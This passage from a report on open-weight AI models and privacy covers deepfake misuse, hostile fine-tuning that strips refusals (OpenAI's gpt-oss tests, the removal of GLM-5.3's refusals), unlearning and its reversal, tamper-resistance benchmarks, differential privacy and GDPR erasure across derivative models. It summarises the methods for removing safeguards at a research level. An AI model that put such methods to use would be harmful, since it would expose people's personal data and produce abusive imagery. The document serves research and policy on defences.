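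The researchers conclude that the events moved activity between sites without reducing it overall. Their results are strong evidence that activity on these sites did not fall immediately, but weaker evidence that the law or the closure caused the rise. AI tools were improving over the same months, which would increase posts on a deepfake board but not on the boards used for comparison. On one site, the increase began before the House vote. The data also ends nearly eight months before websites had to remove pictures on request, so the study could not measure the effect of that requirement.

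Enforcement has since begun. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer tools for undressing people in photographs, and TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports seizures in June. Neither step targeted adapters, and no study seems to have measured yet whether either reduced the number of fakes.

### Hosted services can make the same pictures

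Restricting open models would not end the abuse, because hosted services can produce similar pictures. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok, xAI's hosted assistant, generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is more than 270,000 a day, compared with about 590 fakes a day on the 4chan board they studied. The comparison is rough, since "sexualised" includes pictures that are not nude and the board's count covers only what people chose to post, but one hosted service with weak safeguards can evidently cause harm on a very large scale.

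Many smaller hosted services exist only for this purpose. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* covers 20 such websites, most of which explicitly offer to undress women. Users need only a photograph. Some of these services may well run open models.

The providers differ in what they can do about it.

| Provider | Before someone makes a picture | After learning of misuse |
|---|---|---|
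| Hosted image service | Check the photograph, the request and the result | Suspend the account and strengthen the filters for all users |
| Site that runs other people's tools | Require the same checks from those who build the tools | Shut down the tool |
| Site that offers models for download | Refuse uploads or ask for evidence of consent | Delete the file and ban the uploader, without reaching existing copies |
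| Developer of an open image model | Filter the training data | Withdraw its own page or publish a safer version |

A host has more control but may choose not to use it. The operator of a website that sells fake nudes has no reason to block them, so outsiders have to act against the site. This is easier than acting against a downloaded adapter, because the site needs a domain, a payment service and computers, and it stops working for everyone if it loses them.

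Laws aimed at the tools can also be too broad. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both the apps and Grok's conduct but argues that the law is so broad that it violates free speech rights.

Hugging Face belongs in two rows of the table because it cannot inspect what people do with an adapter on their own computers, but Spaces run on Hugging Face's computers. AI Forensics found the problem in seven of the nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces it tested. Users build Spaces in many different ways, so scanning every one may be as difficult as the company says, but it could check the most popular ones by hand and shut down those that fail.

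## What developers do before release to limit later changes

Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not remove the copies people already had. A developer of open weights therefore has to act before release, and even then it can only make harmful changes harder. Casper and colleagues point out that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Most research on making this harder concerns biological weapons and hacking, so its value for protecting personal data must be partly inferred.

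### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could. Developers had usually tested only the version they planned to release, for example by counting how many unsafe requests it refused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a count gives little information about what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals.

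The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

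The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one internal test but did worse on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average. The hacking version hardly improved. None of the models completed an attack in any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

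Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a threshold in its safety rules. In biology, a model at that level can give a novice real help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It decided that the release would not, because another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

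The answer to the second question depends on what other developers have released, so the standard changes as they release more models. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the best one before it. Each release would look like a small step, but after ten releases the best open model would score 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the added risk. OpenAI's High threshold does not depend on its competitors, although OpenAI sets it and judges whether a model has reached it.

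The researchers compared gpt-oss with other open models without fine-tuning those models, so they probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more advanced than it was. That made the comparison cautious, but the researchers could test only the methods they had in 2025, with fairly small training sets and simple tools. Attackers can apply better methods to the same weights for years.

OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss did not involve personal data. OpenAI tracked risks in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so the exercise did not establish whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss to reveal details about real people.

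Few other developers reported this much. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of language models, covering releases up to October 2025. Only OpenAI described hostile fine-tuning of its own models before release, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering. In its report on GLM-4.5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.3, Z.ai mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard covered by the review. Developers may do more than they report, and later models may differ.

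### Deep Ignorance

A model might be harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

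Their filter has two stages. A simple program looks for words from a list of biological terms and lets through any document with too few of them, about 92% of the text. A small language model, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training phase.

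The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps, or adjustments of the weights, on about 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted well throughout, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on chosen topics. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

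Ten thousand steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be harder. The public collection they used contains only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material, yet it and its related tests cost their makers more than $200,000.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt, so these models could still answer questions from a supplied text. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers supplied the text and also fine-tuned the model. The results may not apply to a leading model, because the models tested were small and less capable than others of their size, and the tests used multiple-choice questions.

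OpenAI tried a milder measure with less success. It cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same cut. The models differ in other ways, but half of a large body of material may be enough to learn a subject.

Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for habits. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude or compliant without seeing any particular document. By this reasoning, filtering should work for phone numbers if the developer can find them in the data.

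### Why deleted knowledge comes back

A developer that has already trained its model can try unlearning instead. Most methods adjust the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

*L*_forget + *γL*_retain.

The first term is low when the model does badly on the unwanted material, the second is low when the model still does well on everything else, and *γ* sets the balance between them.

As noted earlier, even unrelated fine-tuning can bring deleted knowledge back. To find out why, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, compared the direction in which unlearning moved a model's weights with the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning moved them. The directions were nearly opposite, with a score of −0.92 on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers fine-tuned the model after unlearning,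 its weights moved partly back toward their earlier values, with a score of −0.41 against the unlearning direction.

Their remedy, invariant unlearning (ILU), adds a third term to the sum:

*L*_forget + *γL*_retain + *λG*².

Here *G* is the rate at which the model's error on an unrelated dataset, such as school mathematics problems, changes when its output is scaled slightly up or down, and *λ* sets how much *G* counts. A small *G* means that training on such data would do little to change the scale of the output, so later fine-tuning should disturb the deletion less. In the same comparison as before, fine-tuning after ILU moved the weights at nearly a right angle to the change made by unlearning (0.09), instead of back toward their values before unlearning.

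The table gives the share of questions on hazardous biology that a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly. Random guessing would get about 25% right. RMU is a common unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on a topic towards random patterns. The middle column averages results from six unrelated fine-tuning tasks.

| Model | Before further fine-tuning | After unrelated fine-tuning | After retraining on 60 of the forgotten examples |
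|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64% | 63% | Not applicable |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 46% |

ILU nearly stopped accidental recovery but only limited the effect of deliberate retraining. A competing method designed to resist it held the figure for such retraining to 40%.

The result closest to personal data involves memorised BBC news articles. A standard unlearning method reduced the model's score for word-for-word recall from 58.4 to 2.5, but fine-tuning on an unrelated language task raised it back to 57.3. With ILU, the score stayed at 0. This is encouraging, but a news article is a long text that the developer can identify in advance, while a developer may not know which phone numbers its model has memorised. ReGap also recovered almost nothing further in its single test after unlearning.

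### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to preserve refusals or deletions through hostile fine-tuning. In one approach, the developer simulates such attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make them less effective. This can be slow. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, one such method, TAR, took 7,442 minutes (about five days), while ILU took 118 minutes and protected a deletion equally well.

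Inventors of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other researchers, even the best defences lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and the longer-lasting ones tended to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made the testing more uniform by trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of them with added defences, with 40 settings for each combination. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a ruined model is of little use to an attacker. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The defence TAR reduced the worst result somewhat, but it lowered the model's knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights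 were just as vulnerable in a smaller set of tests.

The defences did better against weak attacks. When the fine-tuning was short and only 2% of the examples were harmful, one carefully adjusted defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a defence might protect a company whose training file accidentally contains a few harmful examples. The study's poor results do not contradict those of *Deep Ignorance*, because the study tested whether models kept refusing, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked the relevant knowledge.

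### Filtering personal details

Personal data is harder to filter out of training data than biology. A model can still learn little biology if the filter misses a few papers, but one missed page could expose a phone number, especially if many websites have copied the page.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that filters miss some personal details, and that some uses, such as healthcare, may need those details. It also found that adding new personal data to training may make personal data easier to extract. A developer who filters data before release therefore can't guarantee how much a derivative model will reveal after someone trains it on customer records. Downstream developers can reduce leakage by masking names, addresses and identity numbers, but this doesn't necessarily end it, according to earlier work cited in *Exploring The Empirical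 Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026).

The developers of Apertus, an open model, took several of these precautions. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they filtered out personally identifiable information and respected website owners' requests not to have their pages used for AI. They also applied requests made by January 2025 to older collections of web pages. These requests come from the site's owner, who may not be the person the page describes.

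The developers also trained Apertus with a form of the Goldfish method, introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024). This method leaves some tokens out of the loss, and they are the same ones each time a passage recurs, so the model never learns to predict them from that passage. If every fourth token is left out, a 50-token passage contains 12 tokens that the model was not trained to predict. Even with a 50% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole passage only about once in 4,096 attempts.

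According to its developers, Apertus hardly ever recited training text word for word, even passages it had seen 128 times, and the method they used, which skips some tokens in training, did not reduce its performance on other tasks. But an email address only three tokens long could fall between the skipped tokens, and the method comes with no mathematical guarantee. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* also cautions that how much text a model can recite does not necessarily predict how much information people can get from it by asking questions, so low word-for-word recall is not enough to show that Apertus would keep a person's details private.

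The evidence for removing duplicates is mostly indirect. Rashid and colleagues recovered far more personal details from a tampered model when those details were repeated, so removing copies should help. It also removes little useful content, since one copy remains. But a person's address may appear on many otherwise different pages, which software that looks for duplicate pages will miss.

Before fine-tuning, a downstream developer can also look for examples that the model is likely to memorise. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes software that predicts which passages these are. Removing the riskiest 10% from collections of program code and chatbot conversations reduced memorisation by 41% to 50%, whereas removing a random 10% changed it by at most 7%. Scores on general tests moved by no more than 1.7 points. About half of the memorisation remained,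 so this measure works best alongside others.

### VaultGemma and differential privacy

Google went further with VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion weights that it trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that using the technique only for fine-tuning protects the fine-tuning data but does not erase what the model memorised earlier.

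VaultGemma's guarantee has an *ε* of at most 2 and covers each stretch of 1,024 tokens. The presence of one stretch can therefore make any outcome of training at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, ignoring the tiny allowance *δ*. Repetition weakens this protection because the guarantee treats each copy as a separate item. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven identical stretches, the limit rises to

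e^(7 × 2) = e^14 ≈ 1.2 million.

This is the mathematical worst case, and actual leakage may be far lower. Most sources contributed each document fewer than three times, but the calculation shows why a developer should remove duplicates even when it uses differential privacy.

To test for memorisation, the researchers took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the passage's next 50. They found no exact or close matches. Using the same test, they found memorised text in every ordinary Gemma model they examined, though less in newer ones.

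The guarantee also holds if someone later changes the model. It limits what anyone can learn about the original training data from the model's weights, whatever they do with those weights, including fine-tuning. Neither Goldfish training nor unlearning guarantees this. But the guarantee does not cover personal data that someone adds later or information that an agent finds with its tools.

Training a model with differential privacy makes it much weaker. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had VaultGemma and other models write encyclopedia articles from titles, then used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. The last two rows of the table come from their study, and the rest come from Sinha and colleagues.

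| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in articles about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, before the articles in the last two tests existed. VaultGemma had probably trained on the science articles and still did no better than GPT-2 on them. Gemma 3 is newer than the Gemma 2 design that Google based VaultGemma on, so differential privacy may not account for the whole difference. But an ordinary Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture also made far fewer errors than VaultGemma, though it had twice as many weights. The checking software did not always agree with human judges, but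 people who separately checked a fine-tuned model also found more errors with differential privacy.

Ramesh and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on invented facts to see how often a fact must appear before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. At an *ε* of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The same effect that keeps a private phone number out of the weights also keeps out useful facts that few documents mention. The models tended to fill such gaps with false statements. If that also happens with questions about people, a model could protect someone's real details and still give out harmful false ones.

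Fine-tuning with differential privacy reduced accuracy less. For a model with 6 billion weights, the share of correct claims about science fell from 56.1% without differential privacy to 53.5% at *ε* = 8. On articles about AI, whose subjects were mostly new to the model, the share fell from 37.7% to 31.6%, slightly below the score before fine-tuning. A hospital could accept such a loss if it wanted the model to learn a writing style, but probably not if it needed the model to learn new medical facts.

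### Unsolved technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, several of which directly affect privacy. One is the lack of a standard test of how well safeguards resist tampering. Results depend on the training settings and the kind of attack, so a developer can make a weak safeguard look strong by choosing an easy test. A good test for personal data would run attacks like Janus and ReGap on the model before release, and compare the results with those from a model that had never seen the target details, to separate memory from guessing. No developer appears to have published such a test for a major open model. Google tested memorisation in VaultGemma as released, without hostile fine-tuning, although the model's mathematical guarantee partly makes up for this.

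Filtering is also difficult at full scale because web text comes in many languages. Apertus, for example, was trained on text in more than 1,800. A filter that recognises an American phone number may miss an address written in Thai. A developer may notice such mistakes only after training has finished, when the surest fix is to filter the data again and retrain the model from scratch.

A developer could also delay losing control through a split release, in which users run part of the model themselves and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its own computers. The developer can then watch how people use the model and repair faults before publishing all of it. This arrangement is slow because the two parts must exchange data for every token. Researchers also don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the withheld layers of a large model.

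Before release, developers can put a hidden watermark in a model's weights to help them later find derivatives that may have inherited a privacy flaw. However, fine-tuning, merging or rounding off the weights can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to see whether one descends from the other, but doing this for every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods work poorly on models merged from several others.

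Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers have limited commercial reasons to solve these problems. Safeguards cost money and can make a model less capable, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not the developer's customers.

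## Who answers for personal data in copied and modified models

People whose details a model has memorised usually have no contract with its developer, but in Europe they have legal rights against whoever controls their data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a person ask an organisation what data it holds about them and, in many cases, have that data corrected or erased. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU. These rights work reasonably well for a database, where one organisation holds a record and can delete it. But thousands of people and organisations may hold copies of an open-weight model, and none of them can simply look up what it contains about a particular person.

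### Controllers and breaches

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A developer that trains a model on web pages is the controller for that training. A company that downloads the model for a customer-service chatbot decides for itself why and how to use it, so it also becomes a controller if the model contains personal data. Someone who runs the model at home for purely private purposes is exempt from the GDPR, but loses that exemption by publishing an altered version for anyone to download.

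A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The controller must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected.

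The legal definition of a personal data breach is narrower than the everyday idea because it requires a breach of security. The duty to report probably applies if thieves take the weights of a hosted model that has memorised phone numbers, or if an attacker gets a tampered chatbot to recite customers' messages. If a developer deliberately publishes weights containing the same phone numbers, nobody has broken through its security, so the 72-hour reporting deadline may never start. The developer may still have acted unlawfully by disclosing the numbers without a valid legal basis.

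### When a model counts as personal data

A person can demand erasure from a model only if the model itself contains personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about whether models do. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data. That September the Irish authority asked for a common position from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. The EDPB concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that only some models trained on personal data are anonymous, so authorities must examine each one.

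The easiest cases are models built to produce data about a particular person. The board's example, a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, cannot be anonymous. By the same reasoning, an adapter trained on photographs of a woman so that an image model can depict her is personal data, even if its pictures break no law on sexual deepfakes. The person who trained and uploaded the adapter is then a controller, but the developer of the original image model probably is not, since that model may have contained nothing about her.

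Any other model is anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting their personal data directly from the model or obtaining it, even by accident, through the model's answers. A model with a low average likelihood is therefore not anonymous if one person's number is easy to recover.

The developer must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on the training data and method, how the model is released, the cost and time involved, and the available technology. The assessment must also cover direct access to the model, unintended reuse, and people who were never supposed to have a copy.

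Public release makes this test much harder to pass. EDPB contrasts a model that only employees can use with a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. Suppose each person who tries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a particular woman's phone number out of the model. If 20 employees try, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20 ≈ 0.2%.

If 30,000 people try, it rises to

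1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 95%.

For comparison, 30,000 is about 1% of the monthly downloads of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, so it overstates the second figure if everyone uses the same method. The board has not set a percentage below which a likelihood counts as insignificant.

Release also weakens a developer's protections, because measures that limit a model's outputs may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the weights. Anyone can fine-tune a published model, and researchers have extracted memorised text that way for a few dollars. A developer that tests only the version with its refusals in place has therefore not tested the methods outsiders are likely to use. Even good test results are evidence of protection only against the attacks tried.

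A developer that claims its model contains no personal data has to prove it. If its documents don't show effective measures, an authority can find that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data. The board lists differential privacy among these measures, and VaultGemma's developers could make a better case than most because their guarantee still holds after later fine-tuning. The claim looks hard to defend for ordinary language models trained on the web. CNIL, the French data protection authority, considers that such models generally contain personal data (*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, 2026).

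### The draft guidelines of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted two sets of draft guidelines, one on anonymisation and one on collecting web pages to train AI, and invited public comments until 30 October. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the board will consider the comments before adopting a final version, and that most of the text in earlier drafts survived this stage. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The EU was also still negotiating wider changes to the GDPR in the summer, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026).

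Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. Even if a developer cannot identify anyone in its own weights, the data counts as personal for a transfer if the developer is likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify people. The data then also counts indirectly as personal for the developer. Publishing weights makes them available to anyone, potentially including a person's partner or neighbours, investigative journalists and cybercriminals, all of whom the EDPB lists as people a controller may have to consider.

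The board also cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people. A licence that forbids extracting personal data does not count as a legal prohibition, because users may ignore it. However, LexBlog reports that CNIL recommends restrictive licences as one of several safeguards when a developer wants to justify an open release. Justifying the release is a separate question from whether the model is anonymous.

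Data can also stop being anonymous over time. The board expects AI agents to make identifying people cheaper and recommends that holders reassess their data periodically. A developer that does so may find a problem in weights it can no longer recall. If the data's anonymity depended on keeping some information secret and that information leaks, the developer must check whether the data has become personal and whether it has to report a breach. A developer whose weights leaked, as LLaMA's did in 2023, would have to make both checks.

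The draft also separates memorised data from guessed data. When someone uses a model to work out a fact about a woman, the result counts against the model's anonymity only if it depends on her own data and not on general knowledge. One way to check is to compare the model with a version trained without her record. If both give the answer equally well, the answer did not come from her data. The ReGap researchers ran a similar check by testing a model that had not been trained on the target addresses.

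By this reasoning, a model is not personal data merely because it can infer an email address from a name and a company's naming rule. The address is still personal data for whoever obtains it. Few developers could afford to train a large model twice to check for one person's data, so this test is practical mainly for small models.

An attack can also count as successful in law if it identifies only one person, provided the attacker can be reasonably confident of the result. In the EDPB's example, someone infers the salaries of a large workforce but gets only one right and cannot tell which, so the attack doesn't count. If a model outputs a few real phone numbers among many invented ones, extracting them might not count either, unless the attacker can find the real ones by calling them.

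The second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It deals mainly with "legitimate interest", the legal basis that private developers often use for collecting web data. The developer's interest must outweigh the effect on the people concerned, and the developer's precautions against later misuse can affect whether it does.

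For example, a company that collects voice recordings for a voice generator cannot rely on legitimate interest if it neither protects the recordings nor limits malicious reuse. A developer of a text model can generally rely on it if the developer uses material that people themselves clearly made public, limits memorisation, restricts harmful outputs and helps people exercise their rights, among other precautions.

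The board expects more when a developer accidentally collects sensitive data, such as health information. The developer should filter the outputs and test whether people can extract the data, and whoever runs the finished system should monitor what it produces. The developer of an open-weight model can run the tests but cannot monitor other people's copies. None of the draft's examples involves an open-weight release, so it is unclear how much credit authorities will give for safeguards that users can remove.

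### One erasure request, many copies

Suppose a woman in Lyon learns that an open-weight model gives out her private phone number, which it memorised from an old web page. The developer published the weights on Hugging Face. A company fine-tuned them for its chatbot, a volunteer made a smaller version, and an anonymous uploader removed the model's refusals and merged the result with another model. Other people have downloaded copies of each version.

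She can send a request to any controller in the chain without first having to establish that its model contains her number. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that she will often know only the product she used. If that is the company's chatbot, she may not know which model it uses, who trained that model, or how many others are derived from it.

Whoever receives the request has to look for her data. CNIL accepts that a controller usually cannot find everything a model has memorised about a person, so the controller may ask her for information, such as the prompts that produced the number. The controller should also check whether the number came from the model. If the chatbot took it from a connected database, whoever added that database has to deal with the request. Graßhoff and colleagues worry that controllers could use their inability to identify people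 as an excuse to refuse requests.

If the developer confirms that the model memorised the number, the most effective remedy is to remove the number from the training data and retrain the model. Repeating the 2.1 million processor-hours that OpenAI spent on gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million at $2 per hour, the price implied by Anthropic's figures for editing GLM-5.3. CNIL allows developers to weigh such costs against the harm to the person, and to handle several requests in one retraining. Developers normally have a month to respond to a request, or up to three months in complex cases.

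CNIL gives two examples of how this weighing might turn out. A developer can in principle refuse to retrain a large language model for a public figure who wants to be removed from it. But when an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, its controller must in principle offer a solution. The woman's case falls between these, because she is a private person whose number could help a stalker, but retraining a large model for her alone would cost millions.

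Graßhoff and colleagues cite work by Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, who reject cost as a reason to refuse and argue that the GDPR entitles people to full retraining because no other method comes with a proven guarantee.

A cheaper remedy is to filter the model's answers. CNIL prefers a general filter for personal details to a list of people who have objected, because the list would itself need protection and might help outsiders identify the people on it. The company can add a filter to its chatbot quickly, so this is the most useful first step for her, although it won't affect the anonymous uploader's copy. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* explains that strong measures against extraction may sometimes take the use of such a system outside the GDPR, provided that the supplier tests and documents them.

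If the developer erases the number from a model it hosts, it only has to update its own copy. If it supplied the weights to particular customers, it must also tell each of them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL recommends giving these customers the new version and, if necessary, requiring them by contract to use it.

A developer that has released a model publicly must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of her request, considering the available technology and the cost. Graßhoff and colleagues say reaching everyone is nearly impossible, noting that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. The developer may not even be able to tell her who the recipients are. An earlier draft of the French guidance, CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), gave open-source publication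 as an example of when a controller may be unable to name them.

This duty to inform applies only to erasure. If the model had wrongly described her as a criminal and she had asked for a correction, the developer of a public model would have no equivalent duty to pass it on.

Informing other controllers does not erase their copies either. Each must decide on the request for itself, and the developer's new weights don't fix models made from the old ones. The company would have to fine-tune the corrected model again, and someone would have to redo the merge. The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to make it, so an authority's ruling against the developer could put pressure on companies that have never heard from the woman.

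Publishing a corrected version of a model may expose the data that was removed. Researchers have shown that an attacker with access to a model before and after unlearning can sometimes reconstruct the deleted data by comparing the two. With open weights, the old version usually remains available to compare.

| Holder | What the woman can ask for | Where the request may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A search for her number, erasure or a filter, and notice to other holders | It cannot find her data, retraining costs too much, or existing copies are out of reach |
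| Company with the chatbot | A filter now and a corrected model later | It may need the developer to correct the original weights |
| Hugging Face | Removal of the files | Its legal duty is uncertain, and copies remain elsewhere |
| Anonymous uploader | Erasure, as from any controller | She cannot find or contact the uploader |
| Private user at home | Nothing under the GDPR | The law exempts purely private use |

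Hugging Face's duty is uncertain because it stores files that other people upload. In the Russmedia case of December 2025, the EU's highest court held that the operator of an online marketplace was a controller of personal data in its users' advertisements. A court might apply similar reasoning to a model-sharing site, but a file of weights does not openly display personal data the way an advertisement displays a phone number.

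If a controller refuses her request, the woman can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Either can order that controller to act. She would need to find each of the other controllers and repeat the process.

### Genmod

CNIL has built a free tool, Genmod, that helps with the search. A user enters the name of an open-weight model and sees the models it came from and those that others made from it. According to CNIL's explanatory notice, *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*, the tool distinguishes four kinds of derivative: fine-tuned models, adapters, merged models and versions with rounded-off weights.

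*Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) described the plan behind the tool, which was to build a family tree of models from Hugging Face's public listings. If a model was trained on someone's personal data, its descendants may contain that data too, and the tree shows which models to check. Hugging Face had about two million models by September 2025, far too many to check by hand.

CNIL released Genmod in November 2025 and an improved version on 26 August 2026. According to CNIL's *AI* (2026), the new version has an English interface, updates its data weekly and searches a whole family tree in about 20 seconds on average. It lists the most downloaded models first, so the woman in Lyon could start with the derivatives that probably reach the most people. She could also trace the company's model back to the original developer, if the company has published its model or disclosed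 which model it used.

The tool cannot show that a particular model contains her number. Fine-tuning may have weakened the model's memorization of it, and merging may have removed it. She would have to test each model or ask its controller to do so. Genmod also doesn't send requests, and a Hugging Face username may not reveal who runs the account.

The family tree covers only publicly listed models, so it omits private copies, torrents and unpublished company models. It can also lack a link between two models if an uploader conceals where one came from. Comparing models' weights, as described earlier, could fill only some of these gaps.

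CNIL has been slower to explain who must answer for each model in the tree. It planned recommendations on responsibility along the AI supply chain, including open-source models, for the second half of 2025. In January 2026, it still described its guidance on dividing responsibility between developers and deployers as forthcoming.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act, a separate law adopted in 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of qualifying open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

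Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission proposed a rule of thumb: this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original,

*C*_modification > *C*_original / 3.

The new provider's duties then cover only the modification. The Commission expected few modifications to reach this level at first. The guideline does not bind courts, and the Commission may revise it.

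Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the computing used to train it. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, a third of which is 700,000. Anthropic needed about 2,200 processor-hours to edit the refusals out of GLM-5.3, roughly 0.3% of that third. The two models differ, so this comparison only indicates the scale.

A modifier who cannot find out how much computing went into the original can use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. If each of Anthropic's processors had performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, roughly the top speed of a common data-centre chip, the edit would have used

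2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹ operations.

That is about a quarter of the lower threshold and 0.2% of the higher one. A person can therefore remove most of a leading model's refusals without becoming a provider under this guideline. The amount of computing is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour.
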